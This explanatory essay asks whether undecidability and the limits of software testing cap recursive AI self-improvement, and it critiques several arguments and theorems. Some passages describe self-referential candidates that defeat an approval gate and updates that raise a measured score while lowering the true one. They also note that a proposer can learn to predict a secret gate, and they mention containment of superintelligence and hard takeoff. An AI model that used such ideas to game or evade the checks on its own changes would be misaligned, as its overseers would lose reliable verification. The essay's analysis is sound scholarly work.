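# Do the halting problem and the limits of software testing cap how far AI can improve?

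## The argument that untestable software will hold AI back

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems continue the work. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, quotes the best-known statement of the idea, which the mathematician I. J. Good made in the mid-1960s. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than people can. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

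Computer scientists have disagreed ever since about whether such a process would accelerate out of control, proceed slowly or stop. Many doubts concern hardware, data or money. Another, raised largely by people who write and test software, is that an AI system is a program, and nobody can fully check a large program. On this view, if each program helps to build the next and none has been fully checked, the process should run into trouble. The argument has the following premises.

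1. A better AI system is a changed program, or a new program that replaces the old one.
2. Someone, or some automatic procedure, has to check the change before anyone relies on it.
3. No procedure can check every possible program for the property that matters.
4. The partial checks that remain, such as running the program on a sample of cases, let some errors through.
5. Those errors accumulate, because large systems consist of many joined parts and because each generation builds on the one before.
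6. Therefore progress slows, or stops at some level.

Premise 3 is mathematical, and the others are claims about engineering. The conclusion joins two quite different outcomes with an "or". The argument works only if errors get through, accumulate faster than anyone removes them, and do more harm than the improvements do good.

### What it means to check a program

A specification is a precise statement of what a program is supposed to do. For a sorting program, it might require that the output contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. Testing means running the program on some inputs and comparing the results with what its makers wanted. A thousand tests of the sorting program show how it behaves on those thousand lists. A formal proof is a machine-checked demonstration that the program meets its specification on all inputs. The proof covers only what is in the specification.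 If the specification requires ascending order but not that the output contain the same items as the input, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

These ideas apply best to hand-written code, where a programmer writes each rule and one wrong character can break the whole program. For a learned system, programmers write a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the system's outputs fit a large collection of examples. No line in the resulting system is the rule for telling a cat from a dog, and nobody has a specification of "cat" against which to prove the system correct. Checking a learned system mostly means measuring how often it is right on examples that weren't used in its training. Current AI systems have learned weights at their core, surrounded by hand-written code that trains them, runs them and connects them to tools.

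The procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change is the gate. It may be a test suite, a proof checker or a human reviewer. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, define precisely the two ways in which an automatic gate can go wrong. Let J(p) be the true score of a program p, meaning how good it really is, whether or not anyone can compute that. Let V(p, q) be the gate's verdict on replacing p with q, where 1 means accept and 0 means reject, and where the gate always reaches a verdict in the end. Then:

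- the gate is sound if V(p, q) = 1 implies J(q) > J(p), so that it never accepts a change that is no improvement;
- the gate is complete if J(q) > J(p) implies V(p, q) = 1, so that it never rejects a change that is one.

A gate can be sound by rejecting every change, or complete by accepting every change. Being both is hard because the gate has no access to J. It relies on a measured score that it can compute about the system, such as the share of tests passed, and a change can raise the measured score while lowering the true score.

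### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The mathematics behind premise 3 begins with the halting problem, the task of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program ever stops. This is trivial in some cases, but in others it is as hard as settling a major open question in mathematics. For example, a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, unsolved since 1742, is false.

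Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all cases. The proof, in its usual modern form, is short. Suppose that there were such a program, H. Given the text of a program P and an input x, H always finishes and correctly answers either "stops" or "runs for ever". Anyone who had H could use it to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program P as its input and does the following:

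- it runs H to find out what P does when P receives its own text as input;
- if H answers "stops", D enters an endless loop;
- if H answers "runs for ever", D stops at once.

When D runs on its own text, H is wrong either way. If H outputs that D stops, D loops forever, and if H outputs that D runs forever, D stops. This contradicts the assumption that H is never wrong, so H cannot exist.

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single program answers it correctly for every case. The term applies only to questions about infinitely many programs. Any particular program either stops on a given input or does not, and people routinely prove such facts.

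In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes, meaning any such property that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, all of these properties are undecidable in general. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a thousand lines, which counting settles. For example, no program R can always tell whether a program prints 1 when it receives the input 0. If R existed, we could take any program P and input x and write a new program Q that ignores its own input, runs P on x, and then prints 1. Q would reach the printing step only if P stops on x, so R's answer about Q would reveal whether P stops on x, and R would solve the halting problem. Similar constructions work for other properties.

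Whether one program is a better AI than another is a question of this kind, so long as "better" depends on what the programs do. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this directly. For any level of expected performance that some programs reach and others miss, no procedure can sort all programs correctly into the two groups. Moser and colleagues reach a similar result with a construction much like D, a candidate program that is bad if the gate accepts it and good if the gate rejects it.

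So premise 3 is true, but it supports premise 4 less than it may seem to. The theorems rule out a gate that is both sound and complete for every program. A gate that accepts only changes formally proven to be improvements lets no errors through, provided that the proofs and the specification are right. It also rejects real improvements that nobody has found a proof for. Builders who want more changes accepted can loosen the gate, which lets some errors through. Errors therefore accumulate because of that choice, which builders can make differently for different parts of a system.

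### Arbon, LaForge and a blog post of 2017

The clearest statements of the whole argument are a column in a trade magazine, a message to a mailing list and a programmer's blog post. None reports an experiment or contains a proof, and they reach different conclusions.

Jason Arbon, a software tester and founder of testing companies, wrote the column *The Machines will Stumble*. It is undated, but the byline names his firm AppDiff. TechWell's *Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on the Future of Testing* (2016) places him there in September 2016, and the firm had become Test.ai by December 2019, according to Harvard D3's *Putting AI bots to the test*. Arbon also lists Stephen Hawking, who died in March 2018, among those who currently worry about AI. The column therefore most likely dates from between 2016 and early 2018, well before AI systems could write large programs.

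Arbon argues that testing limits how fast machines can improve, and that human judgement limits how intelligent they can become. Machines that rewrite themselves must verify that each new version is better than the last, and he expects this testing to be the limiting factor that keeps them from "breakaway", his word for rapid self-improvement. People's judgement sets the standard because systems learn from examples that people have labelled. A machine that could generate every possible program would still have to find the intelligent ones, like a reader in the Library of Babel, the imaginary library that holds every possible book. Arbon argues that it takes intelligence to recognise intelligence, and more of it to recognise a greater intelligence. He rejects the alternative of letting programs compete in a simulated world because the design of the world determines the result, just as a world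 with tall trees fills up with giraffes. He concludes that machines are limited to "near-human intelligence at best".

The library comparison gets an important part of training wrong. Arbon describes the computer changing a few numbers at random and trying again until a version works. The standard method for neural networks instead calculates in which direction a small change to each weight would reduce the error on the examples, and moves the weights that way. Training can therefore use wrong answers to find a better version, whereas a bad book in the library gives no clue to where a better one is. This correction doesn't affect his point about human standards, although game-playing programs have beaten human champions under rules that people wrote. Arbon still works on testing. In August 2026, TestGuild's *Testing AI* (2026) introduced him as the founder of Testers.ai, who now argues that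 AI is absorbing the work of coding.

Stuart LaForge makes the argument from theory in *Runaway AI not likely*, a message sent to the Extropy mailing list on 4 April 2023. The message was a reply to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned of a "hard takeoff", self-improvement so fast that people cannot intervene. Writers such as Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, had used computability theory to argue that people cannot confine a superintelligent machine. LaForge observes that Rice's theorem, a result from the same theory, also limits the machine itself. By this argument, even an expert programmer AI cannot know in advance whether its new code will work on all inputs or trap it in an endless loop, so it must test and debug, which takes time and resources. It would also need at least one partner, so that each could improve the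 other in turn and restore it from a backup if something went wrong. LaForge adds that no single AI could become superhuman at everything, because it would get caught at a local maximum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a better design exists further off.

The point about debugging time is sound, though LaForge doesn't estimate how long it would take. His example, the endless loop, is among the easier failures to handle. An engineer can set a timer and reject any program that hasn't answered within an hour. This will sometimes reject a program that needed one more minute, but no endless loop will get past it. Rice's theorem doesn't imply that a search will get stuck at a local maximum. That depends on what changes the search can make and how it chooses among them, and the theorem covers neither. LaForge calls a hard takeoff possible but unlikely, partly on other grounds,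 such as the need for experiments to gain knowledge and for hardware that someone would notice.

The blog post *Halting of the AI superintelligence* (24 July 2017), written by a programmer, treats the halting problem as proof that verifying most programs takes as much processing as running them in full. To prove a new version of itself free of faults, an AI would first have to run that version for its entire life. The post predicts that the AI will therefore skip the proof, make the change, and eventually introduce an error that destroys it some generations later. Tracing the error would require a store of every earlier generation and its data, and probably human help. The post concludes that this dependence would keep the AI "at best slightly inferior to humans".

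This overstates what Turing proved. A program that counts to 10^100 and then stops would outlast the universe if anyone ran it, but a reader can quickly see that it stops. Some programs allow no such shortcut, but programmers can avoid writing them where reliability matters. The post makes a stronger point about the obvious remedy, a group of AIs that check and repair one another. Its author objects that the AIs would borrow improvements from one another or arrive at similar ones, and so would have the same faults. Engineers call the resulting errors correlated, meaning that several components make them on the same cases, so comparing the components' answers does not reveal them.

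Yampolskiy's 2015 conference paper, *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, compares the build-up of errors over generations to the accumulation of mutations in living things. Errors that do no harm at first are very hard to detect, and they may build on one another until the system malfunctions or misjudges the quality of its own successors.

Whether this happens depends on two rates. Suppose that each generation brings in *a* new errors that the gate misses, and that ordinary use and repair later remove a fraction *r* of all the errors present. The number of errors E then changes from one generation to the next according to

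E(n+1) = (1 − r) · E(n) + a.

If nobody ever finds an old error, the removal rate r is zero and the total number of errors, E, grows without limit, as the 2017 post describes. If r is above zero and steady, E approaches a/r, where a is the number of new errors per generation. For example, with ten new errors per generation and a fifth of the existing ones removed each time, the total levels off at fifty. Either rate can change. A larger system may take in more errors with each change, and the harmless-looking errors that worry Yampolskiy have a low r. But people can measure both rates in real projects, and the halting problem doesn't determine either of them.

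### A scholarly version, without the halting problem

In *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents* (2016), the philosopher John Symons and Jack Horner give the most careful version of the claim that nobody can know what errors a large program contains. They discuss science that relies on software, and try to show that the limit does not come from human weakness. They imagine a "post-human agent", a finite being bound only by mathematics, the speed of light and the finite lifetime of its universe. They argue that even this agent cannot in general work out how errors are distributed in a software system, including systems for which the halting problem poses no difficulty.

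Symons and Horner argue by elimination. Ordinary statistics requires that the errors behave like a random variable, and the agent cannot be sure of that for a large program, because a finite sample may miss a part where they don't. The only other known general method is to test every path through the program's if-then branches. With one branch in every ten lines, a program of 1,000 lines has about 2^100 paths, or roughly 10^30. At one test per second, testing them all would take some 10^13 lifetimes of the universe. Even if each test took only the few nanoseconds that light needs to cross a metre, the total would be on the order of ten thousand lifetimes. A program of a million lines has about 10^30,000 paths. Symons and Horner also consider model checking, a family of automatic methods that verify a description of the program's behaviour. They grant that it has proved some device drivers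 correct, but they object that it works only for programs in a restricted language and that the checking software is itself too large to test fully.

The arithmetic is right, and faster machines will not make exhaustive testing possible. The step about statistics is the weak one. If a tester draws inputs at random from the situations in which people will use the program, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, however complex the code. The sample may well miss a rare fault, but it still puts an upper limit on how often users will encounter one, provided that future use resembles the sample. That condition fails when a system is used in new situations, which is likely to happen with AI systems as each generation becomes more capable.

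Symons and Horner draw no conclusion about how capable software can become. They caution in a footnote that their result does not mean that sciences that use software are less reliable than sciences that don't. A programmer may still improve a program without being able to list its errors.

### Brittle software and the obstacles to self-improvement

An older form of the argument doesn't rely on theorems. In *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) attacked the belief that faster hardware would soon produce machines that outgrow humanity. He argued that processors had improved exponentially while software had not. For example, a program that indexed the files on his laptop had once taken an hour, but ten years later it took all night on a far faster machine. The amount of data had grown, many algorithms slow down more than proportionally as their task grows, and disk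 capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to disks. Above all, Lanier blamed brittleness. Software "breaks before it bends", so as programs get larger, dealing with old code and small incompatibilities between parts written in different contexts becomes most of the work.

In *One Half of an Argument*, Ray Kurzweil (2001), an inventor who had developed software for forty years, replied for the optimists. He accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the habit of judging a field's future by the difficulties in one's own current work. He pointed to complex software that rarely fails, such as the programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in intensive care. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. He also argued that neural networks and other self-organising methods allow a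 system to become more complex without the brittleness of explicit rules.

Kurzweil's reliable programs show that careful work can make software reliable on a well-defined task, but not that it can do the same for a machine that rewrites itself. He bases his productivity estimate on his own experience, and in making it he concedes Lanier's point that software lags far behind hardware. The remark about neural networks has held up best, since learned weights are now central to AI systems and one wrong number among billions rarely matters. But brittle software has the advantage that its crashes are visible. A learned system that has gone wrong may produce an answer that looks correct, which is harder for a gate to catch.

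Yampolskiy's conference paper lists the theoretical obstacles to self-improvement. Rice's theorem implies that a self-improving program searching blindly through all possible programs could not test an arbitrary one for intelligence. Yampolskiy notes that programs designed for a specific goal avoid this problem, which is a large exception, since nobody builds AI systems by picking programs at random. He thinks other difficulties remain even then. A change may make a system better at chess and worse at poker, and someone must decide whether that counts as an improvement. Nobody knows how to test for intelligence well above the tester's own. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a sufficiently rich formal system cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent, which makes it hard for a program to prove that successors reasoning as it does will reason correctly. The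 gains from self-improvement may also shrink to nothing. In his longer survey, Yampolskiy gives the example of applying a program that speeds up other programs to its own code, perhaps gaining 20 per cent on the first pass, 3 per cent on the second and soon nothing.

The conference paper also contains an attempted proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, then rewrites itself into a program that can. The rewriting was one of its own steps, so it could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning would show that no pupil ever learns anything. It confuses being unable to solve a problem now with being unable to ever solve it, and it gives no reason to think later versions won't be faster or more accurate than earlier ones.

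### Ceiling, slowdown and no guarantee

Writers who share these premises draw three conclusions of very different strength. The ceiling claim is that progress stops at some level. The slowdown claim is that it is slower than it would otherwise be. The no-guarantee claim is that progress may continue, but nobody can certify it in advance.

Arbon claims that AI will hit a ceiling near human level, and the 2017 post puts the ceiling just below that level. Lanier's essay leaves open whether software is inherently unwieldy or only unwieldy because of human error, and calls this the most important question about humanity's future if the optimists' scenarios are at all credible. In Bohemian's *Jaron Lanier*, an interview about the essay, he goes further and says that code cannot keep up with processing power and never will. LaForge makes the narrower claim that no single AI will surpass people at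 every task.

Undecidability alone does not establish any of these claims. Human programmers have no general method for checking programs either, yet software has improved for decades. The proofs of Turing and Rice also contain nothing about a human level of ability. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, a sceptic about runaway improvement, had argued that no growth in performance will make undecidable problems decidable. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, agrees but replies that this is "not a limitation on intelligence explosion", because a system can be superintelligent without solving such problems and there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. Yampolskiy, who gives the longest list of obstacles, therefore does not claim that they impose a ceiling. He leaves open that some upper bound exists, but leans towards the view that runaway improvement will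 happen.

LaForge's main point is that the need for checking will slow AI's progress, and Arbon's column makes the same claim if its argument about human standards is set aside. The slowdown could be small or large, since checking might take a hundredth of the effort behind each new system or nearly all of it, and AI systems may speed up the checking as well as the writing of code. Neither LaForge nor Arbon estimates the size of the slowdown.

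The academic papers argue for the no-guarantee claim, which has the firmest support. Symons and Horner make a version of it for scientific software, and Moser and colleagues prove one for gates. Besides its result about evaluators, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* proves that a self-modifying system can still reach every possible program. Such a system could therefore reach a better successor even if no procedure can reliably identify it as better.

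## What undecidability rules out for a program that improves itself

Rice's theorem shows that no gate can be right about every program, but it doesn't produce a change that a given gate would get wrong. Moser and colleagues construct one. They acknowledge that their first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's and claim no new mathematics. The construction is still useful because it shows what must be true for a gate to fail, and therefore which restrictions on a self-improving system prevent that failure. They also provide a version of their three main theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

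### A candidate that runs its own gate

The true score J in the proof is deliberately crude. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 on input 0, and it scores 0 if it outputs anything else or never stops. Replacing p with q is an improvement only if p scores 0 and q scores 1. The gate V can be any program that reads the texts of p and q and always finishes with a verdict.

Let p be a program that outputs 0 and stops, so that J(p) = 0. For any gate V, there is a candidate q that does the following on the input 0:

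- it runs V on the proposal to replace p with q;
- if V accepts, q outputs 0;
- if V rejects, q outputs 1.

To run V on its own text, q must first obtain that text. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that q can be written to do this, and programmers use the same technique to write programs that print their own source code.

If V accepts q, then q outputs 0, so J(q) = 0 and V is not sound, because it has accepted a change that is not an improvement. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1, so J(q) = 1 and V is not complete, because it has rejected a real improvement. Since V always either accepts or rejects, no gate can be both sound and complete (Theorem 1).

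The same proof works for any score J that depends only on what a program does, as long as two programs can have different scores. J could be an agent's average reward in a simulated world, for example, or its success rate on a set of tasks. The candidate behaves like the lower-scoring program if V accepts it and like the higher-scoring one if V rejects it.

It matters that the gate always finishes. A gate could instead run q on input 0 and accept as soon as q outputs 1. With the p above, this gate never accepts a bad change and eventually accepts every good one. But if q runs forever, so does the gate, and its builders never learn whether to keep waiting.

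In this proof, if V is sound, it must reject q, and the rejection makes q an improvement. Anyone who knows that V is sound can therefore work out that q is better than p, although V cannot accept q.

### Searching, guessing and hiding the gate

Builders usually need only one good change, rather than a correct verdict on every candidate. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a search program S, which receives p and a program that generates a list of candidates. S may read that program's code. It must always finish, and it must return either a candidate from the list or a report that it found no improvement. If the list contains a real improvement, S must return one.

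Theorem 2 shows that this easier task is impossible too. The counterexample is a list that begins with a candidate q and continues with endless copies of p. On the input 0, q runs S on this list. If S returns q, then q outputs 0 and is no improvement. If S returns anything else, q outputs 1 and is the only improvement on the list, so S has either missed it or returned a copy of p, which cannot be better than p.

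Proposition 1 extends Theorem 1 to gates that toss coins, even though q could not predict their verdicts. Suppose a gate always finishes, however the coins fall, and gives the right verdict on every pair of programs with probability at least 2/3. For any one pair, only finitely many sequences of tosses are then possible. A program without randomness could simulate all of them, add up the exact probability of acceptance and accept if it is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which contradicts Theorem 1, so the random gate cannot exist.

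The two-thirds limit applies to the worst pair of programs, not to how often a gate can be right overall. Builders care about the candidates their system actually produces, and a gate could be right about 99 in every 100 of those and still fail on a pair that the system never produces.

Keeping the gate's code secret prevents a proposer from writing q on purpose, but it doesn't make the gate sound and complete, because q exists whether or not anyone can find it. Secrecy also tends to weaken over time, since a system that learns which of its proposals passed can gradually learn to predict the gate. A gate that changes after each verdict has a different failing candidate in each state. Dividing the work among several AIs, as in the partnership that LaForge proposed, doesn't remove the problem, because a single program can simulate the whole group. Using a source of candidates that has no information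 about the gate does block the construction. Moser and colleagues consider this a strong restriction, since it rules out all feedback from the gate to the proposer.

### What a time limit restores

The impossibility disappears if the gate gives each candidate a fixed amount of time and considers only finitely many candidates. Let J_T(p) be 1 if p outputs 1 on the input 0 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. This is a measured score, because anyone can compute it by running p for T steps.

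Theorem 3 describes a search that works for this score. It first runs the current program for T steps. It then generates up to B candidates, giving up on any that takes too long to generate, and runs each for T steps. It returns the first one with a higher measured score than the current program, or reports that there is none. The search always finishes, and if all B candidates are generated in time and at least one is an improvement, it finds an improvement. The limits on time and number of candidates can grow from one generation to the next, as long as the search can compute them before it starts.

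To depend on the result of the search, the self-referring candidate q has to run the search inside itself. The search runs candidates for up to T steps each, so it takes more than T steps in total. q therefore runs out of time partway through the search, before it has output anything. Its measured score is 0, and the search correctly passes over it.

If q kept running, however, its copy of the search would end without choosing q, and q would then output 1. The search has therefore missed q, which is an improvement by the true score. The time limit replaces J with a score that a gate can judge reliably, but the gate is still unreliable about J. A test suite with a timeout does the same. The difference between the two scores can matter a great deal over many rounds, since Moser and colleagues also construct a series of updates that each raise the measured score and lower the true one.

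In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as meeting set standards on a specified distribution of tasks within a budget of computing, memory and time. Majumdar argues from Rice's theorem that no program can correctly sort all agents into those that have AGI and those that don't. The paper concludes that any scheme for recursive self-improvement is "ill-posed" if the agent must certify its own generality or its successor's.

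Majumdar's proof applies Rice's theorem directly, although that theorem covers programs with no limit on running time and Majumdar's agents must keep to a budget. Moser and colleagues prove that a program can compute an agent's expected reward exactly when the number of rounds is fixed, computation in each round is limited, there are finitely many actions and observations, and a program can calculate the environment's probabilities and rewards. An endless supply of different tasks might still make certification undecidable, but that would need a separate argument. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also warns against relying on Rice's theorem here, arguing that it cannot in general settle whether a machine's traits are decidable. In any case, a system that accepts successors based on test results doesn't need the certificate that Majumdar rules out. Majumdar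 states that the framework is not an argument against progress in AI.

### Improvement by proof

The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003), is the best-known design for a self-rewriting program that accepts only proven improvements.

The machine starts with a program for solving the task at hand, a second program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever its designers know about its environment, and a measure of success called utility. Utility might be the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's working life, taking into account the resources that computing uses.

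The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code and a proof that making this rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, the machine makes the change. The rewrite can replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

A machine that keeps its present code also keeps searching, and might find a better rewrite later. A proof that switching now is better than keeping the present code has to take those later chances into account. Schmidhuber therefore shows that each rewrite is the best available, given the axioms and the initial search method, and that the machine doesn't get stuck at a local maximum. This is a counterexample to LaForge's suggestion that Rice's theorem would trap a self-improving program there.

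The machine must ignore every improvement that it cannot prove. Schmidhuber notes that it may lack a proof because its axioms are too weak or because the proof needs more time or memory than it has. Moser and colleagues argue that any system that accepts only proven improvements will miss infinitely many real ones, even with unlimited time.

- A computer can list every change that the gate would ever accept, by generating all possible texts in order and checking whether each is a valid proof.
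- No computer can list every real improvement under the crude score J. Such a list would reveal, for every program that never outputs 1, that it never does. Anyone could then find out whether a given program outputs 1 by running it and watching the list at the same time, which would solve an undecidable problem.

No program can list every improvement. If the gate that approves changes missed only finitely many improvements, a program could list them all by adding the missed ones to those the gate approves. The gate must therefore miss infinitely many.

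A gate that misses infinitely many improvements can still accept infinitely many others, just as a list of all the odd numbers misses every even number but never runs out. The argument doesn't show what share of the useful improvements the gate misses, or how valuable the missed ones are. In this example, the only difficulty is proving that the old program never outputs 1. After that, running the new program until it outputs 1 proves any real improvement. Under a more realistic score, such as giving correct answers on all inputs, the new program would be hard to assess as well.

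For present-day AI, the axioms are a more immediate obstacle. A Gödel machine needs a formal description of its environment and of success, and nobody has one for a system meant to hold a helpful conversation. Schmidhuber plays down the loss of useful rewrites that can't be proved useful, remarking that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But engineers often improve systems without proof by trying a change, measuring the result and keeping the change if the result is good. The later Darwin Gödel Machine does the same.

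### Trusting a successor that reasons in the same way

A system that relies on proof faces a further difficulty when its successor also relies on proof. Suppose that an agent acts only after proving, in some formal system F, that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same F. The agent can't check each of the successor's future actions in advance, since a successor whose every decision the agent could already predict would be of little use. It has to argue in general terms:

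- the successor will take an action only if F proves that the action is safe;
- whatever F proves is true;
- therefore the successor's actions will be safe.

The problem is the second step, because of Löb's theorem, which applies to any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic. If F proves "if F proves P, then P is true" for some statement P, then F also proves P. An agent that could prove the second step for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1, so if F is consistent, the agent cannot complete this argument within F.

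The agent may still be able to approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, whose reliability F can prove. But that successor could approve only a still weaker one, and after enough generations the system would be too weak to prove much. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. A successor may be both safe and more capable even when the agent has no proof that it is.

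Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, take up Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can consider its successor's conclusions very likely to be true without claiming to have proved them. They sketch proofs that, under certain conditions, an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers to rewrite the way it makes decisions. Properties that persist through self-modification are said to "tile", like a pattern that repeats across a floor.

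The proofs depend on demanding conditions. The simplest covers an agent that chooses its behaviour for all possible situations in one computation. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because no later version of the agent makes its own decisions, so the agent never has to trust a successor's decisions. Another of their proofs covers an agent that decides case by case, but it assumes that the agent's separate decisions never work against one another. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and go on to try others. Probabilistic reasoning avoids Löb's theorem, but the agent still needs good grounds for its confidence in a successor.

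### From the theorems to a forecast

Someone who uses these results to predict that AI will stall would also have to show that undecidable cases come up in practice and that they block progress at a particular level, since neither claim follows from the theorems.

A question can be undecidable in general but easy in most of the cases that matter. For example, no program can always tell whether two other programs compute the same thing. Yet compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, constantly replace pieces of code with faster equivalents, using transformations known to be safe and leaving the rest of the code alone. A self-improving program could similarly pick a promising change, search for an hour for a proof that it is an improvement, and try another change if it found none. It would miss some real improvements, but it would get stuck only when it ran out of improvements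 with reasonably short proofs, and Rice's theorem gives no reason to expect that to happen soon.

The theorem doesn't exclude it either. The most valuable changes to an AI system, such as a better training method, may well be among those for which nobody can find a proof. Whether they are depends on how AI systems work, which researchers have to find out by studying them.

### Machines with finite memory

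Turing's proof also assumes a machine with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with n bits of memory can be in at most 2^n states. If it runs for more than 2^n steps without outside input or randomness, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. Running a program for that many steps is therefore enough to decide whether it stops, so strictly speaking, the halting problem is decidable for every real computer.

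This makes little practical difference, because even one kilobyte of memory (8,192 bits) has about 10^2466 possible states. The checker also needs a counter roughly as large as the memory it is checking, so a computer could not use this method on programs that fill its own memory.

Much faster methods exist for many programs, but no method is fast for all of them. Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove this for the question of whether a program stops within T steps. Let A be a system that answers such questions and may abstain but is never wrong. We can write a program that runs A to check whether the program itself stops within T steps. If A answers "no", the program stops at once. If A answers "yes" or abstains, the program loops forever.

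A cannot answer "yes", because the program would then loop. If A answers "no" with more than a few steps to spare, the program stops within T steps, so A is wrong. A therefore has to abstain unless it takes almost T steps, which is about as long as running the program would take. But the correct answer is "no", and the proof is short. The program can stop only if A answers "no", and A's answers are never wrong, so the program doesn't stop within T steps.

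With finite memory or a deadline, the self-referring program no longer makes the question undecidable, but it can make the question take a lot of computation to answer. This is stronger support for the claim that these limits slow AI improvement than for the claim that they cap it. But the result concerns specially constructed programs, so it doesn't show how much computation it takes to check the programs that people or AI systems usually write.

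### No particular level of ability

Moser and colleagues state that their theorems do not imply that self-improvement cannot occur. Their crude score has only two levels, and a program moves from the lower to the higher by printing a 1. No gate can recognise even this step in every case, yet programs that print a 1 exist, so the lack of a perfect gate is not enough to stop progress. The same undecidability is present at every level of ability, so it cannot explain why progress would stop at one level and not at another.

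An ideal that no program can reach may also leave room for endless improvement towards it. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, gives the example of Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that can find any regularity in a sequence of symbols. No program can carry it out in full, but programs can approximate it, and Hall sees no barrier to better and better approximations. He concludes that no theorem could set a fixed limit on progress. That claim is too strong for real machines, because the approximations could require an impractical amount of computation long before they became good. But the example shows that a task can be uncomputable in its ideal form without having a best achievable version.

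Hall found better evidence for a ceiling in the history of AI. By 2007, researchers had been trying for half a century to build programs that learn and extend themselves without limit, and every attempt had stalled. The best-known examples were AM and Eurisko, by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, which worked well at first and then stopped making progress. Sceptics called the hope of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". In Hall's account, these programs stalled because they could no longer search effectively as the things they were building became more complex. That obstacle is real but different from undecidability, and it stopped those programs far below human ability.

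### Whether people are exempt

Arbon and the 2017 blog post predict a ceiling near human level. The theorems could support that prediction only if people had some ability to check programs that programs themselves lack. People seem to have no such advantage, since they have no general method for checking programs either.

The programmer Winston Ewert, in *Programmer*, an excerpt from a 2023 book, argues that people have an advantage over AI. He considers partial halting detectors, which can tell whether some programs stop. He thinks the only way to get an accurate detector is to use a more powerful one. If so, people could build only AI systems with weaker detectors than their own, and those systems could build only systems with even weaker detectors. AI would never match people, and recursive self-improvement would never start.

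Taken literally, the premise is false. A detector could run any given program for N steps, answer "stops" if the program has stopped, and otherwise abstain. It would never be wrong. Doubling N gives a detector that settles every case the old one did and some others, and a program can make that change to itself without consulting a more powerful detector. A detector that searches for proofs that programs run forever also settles more cases with more time, provided its axioms are true. Ewert might reply that running for longer is not the same as being more intelligent, or that people had to supply the axioms. Either reply would need a different premise, about insight or the origin of axioms, and he would then have to show that machines cannot improve in that respect.

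Ewert accepts that, by the same premise, natural selection is too simple a process to have produced the human mind. He concludes that the mind must ultimately come from a non-computational intelligence that the halting problem does not limit. Anyone who adopts his argument against self-improving AI therefore also has to reject the standard account of human evolution.

Such an intelligence would also conflict with the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can compute any function a physical process can compute. Fox explains why many physicists and computer scientists accept it. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics governs all physical systems. Quantum computers can simulate any quantum system, and ordinary computers can simulate quantum computers, though sometimes far more slowly. The thesis is not a theorem, and a discovery in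 physics could overturn it. But if it holds, brains cannot decide the halting problem any more than computers can.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove a difference between people and certain AI systems without assuming anything special about minds. They define three properties:

- a system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may abstain;
- it is trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate;
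- it is human-level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

Their main theorem is that no system can have all three. In the simplest version of the proof, the system A always finishes and uses no randomness. We write a program G that runs A on the question of whether G stops. If A answers "yes", G loops forever, and otherwise G stops. An accurate A cannot answer "yes", because G would then loop, so G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can therefore prove that G stops, but A can never give that answer. Similarly, the sound gate had to reject a candidate that an outsider could see was good.

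A weaker version covers calibrated systems, meaning here those whose stated probabilities are within 0.25 of the true ones. For any such system that always finishes, there is a program that stops with at least 99 per cent probability, but the system always abstains on it.

In the main proof, people can show that G stops because they assume that A is accurate. If A made the same assumption, it would conclude that G stops, answer "yes" and be wrong. Löb's theorem describes this difficulty with self-trust. A second AI system could make the assumption as safely as people can and also prove that G stops. So anyone outside a system can have this advantage over it, whether they are a person or a machine.

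A person can be in A's position too. A program could display the question "Will this program ever stop?" on Alice's screen. If she types "yes", it loops forever. If she types anything else, or nothing for an hour, it stops. Alice cannot truthfully type "yes". Her colleague Bob, who knows that she never says anything false, can work out that the program will stop, so by the strict definition Alice isn't a human-level reasoner either.

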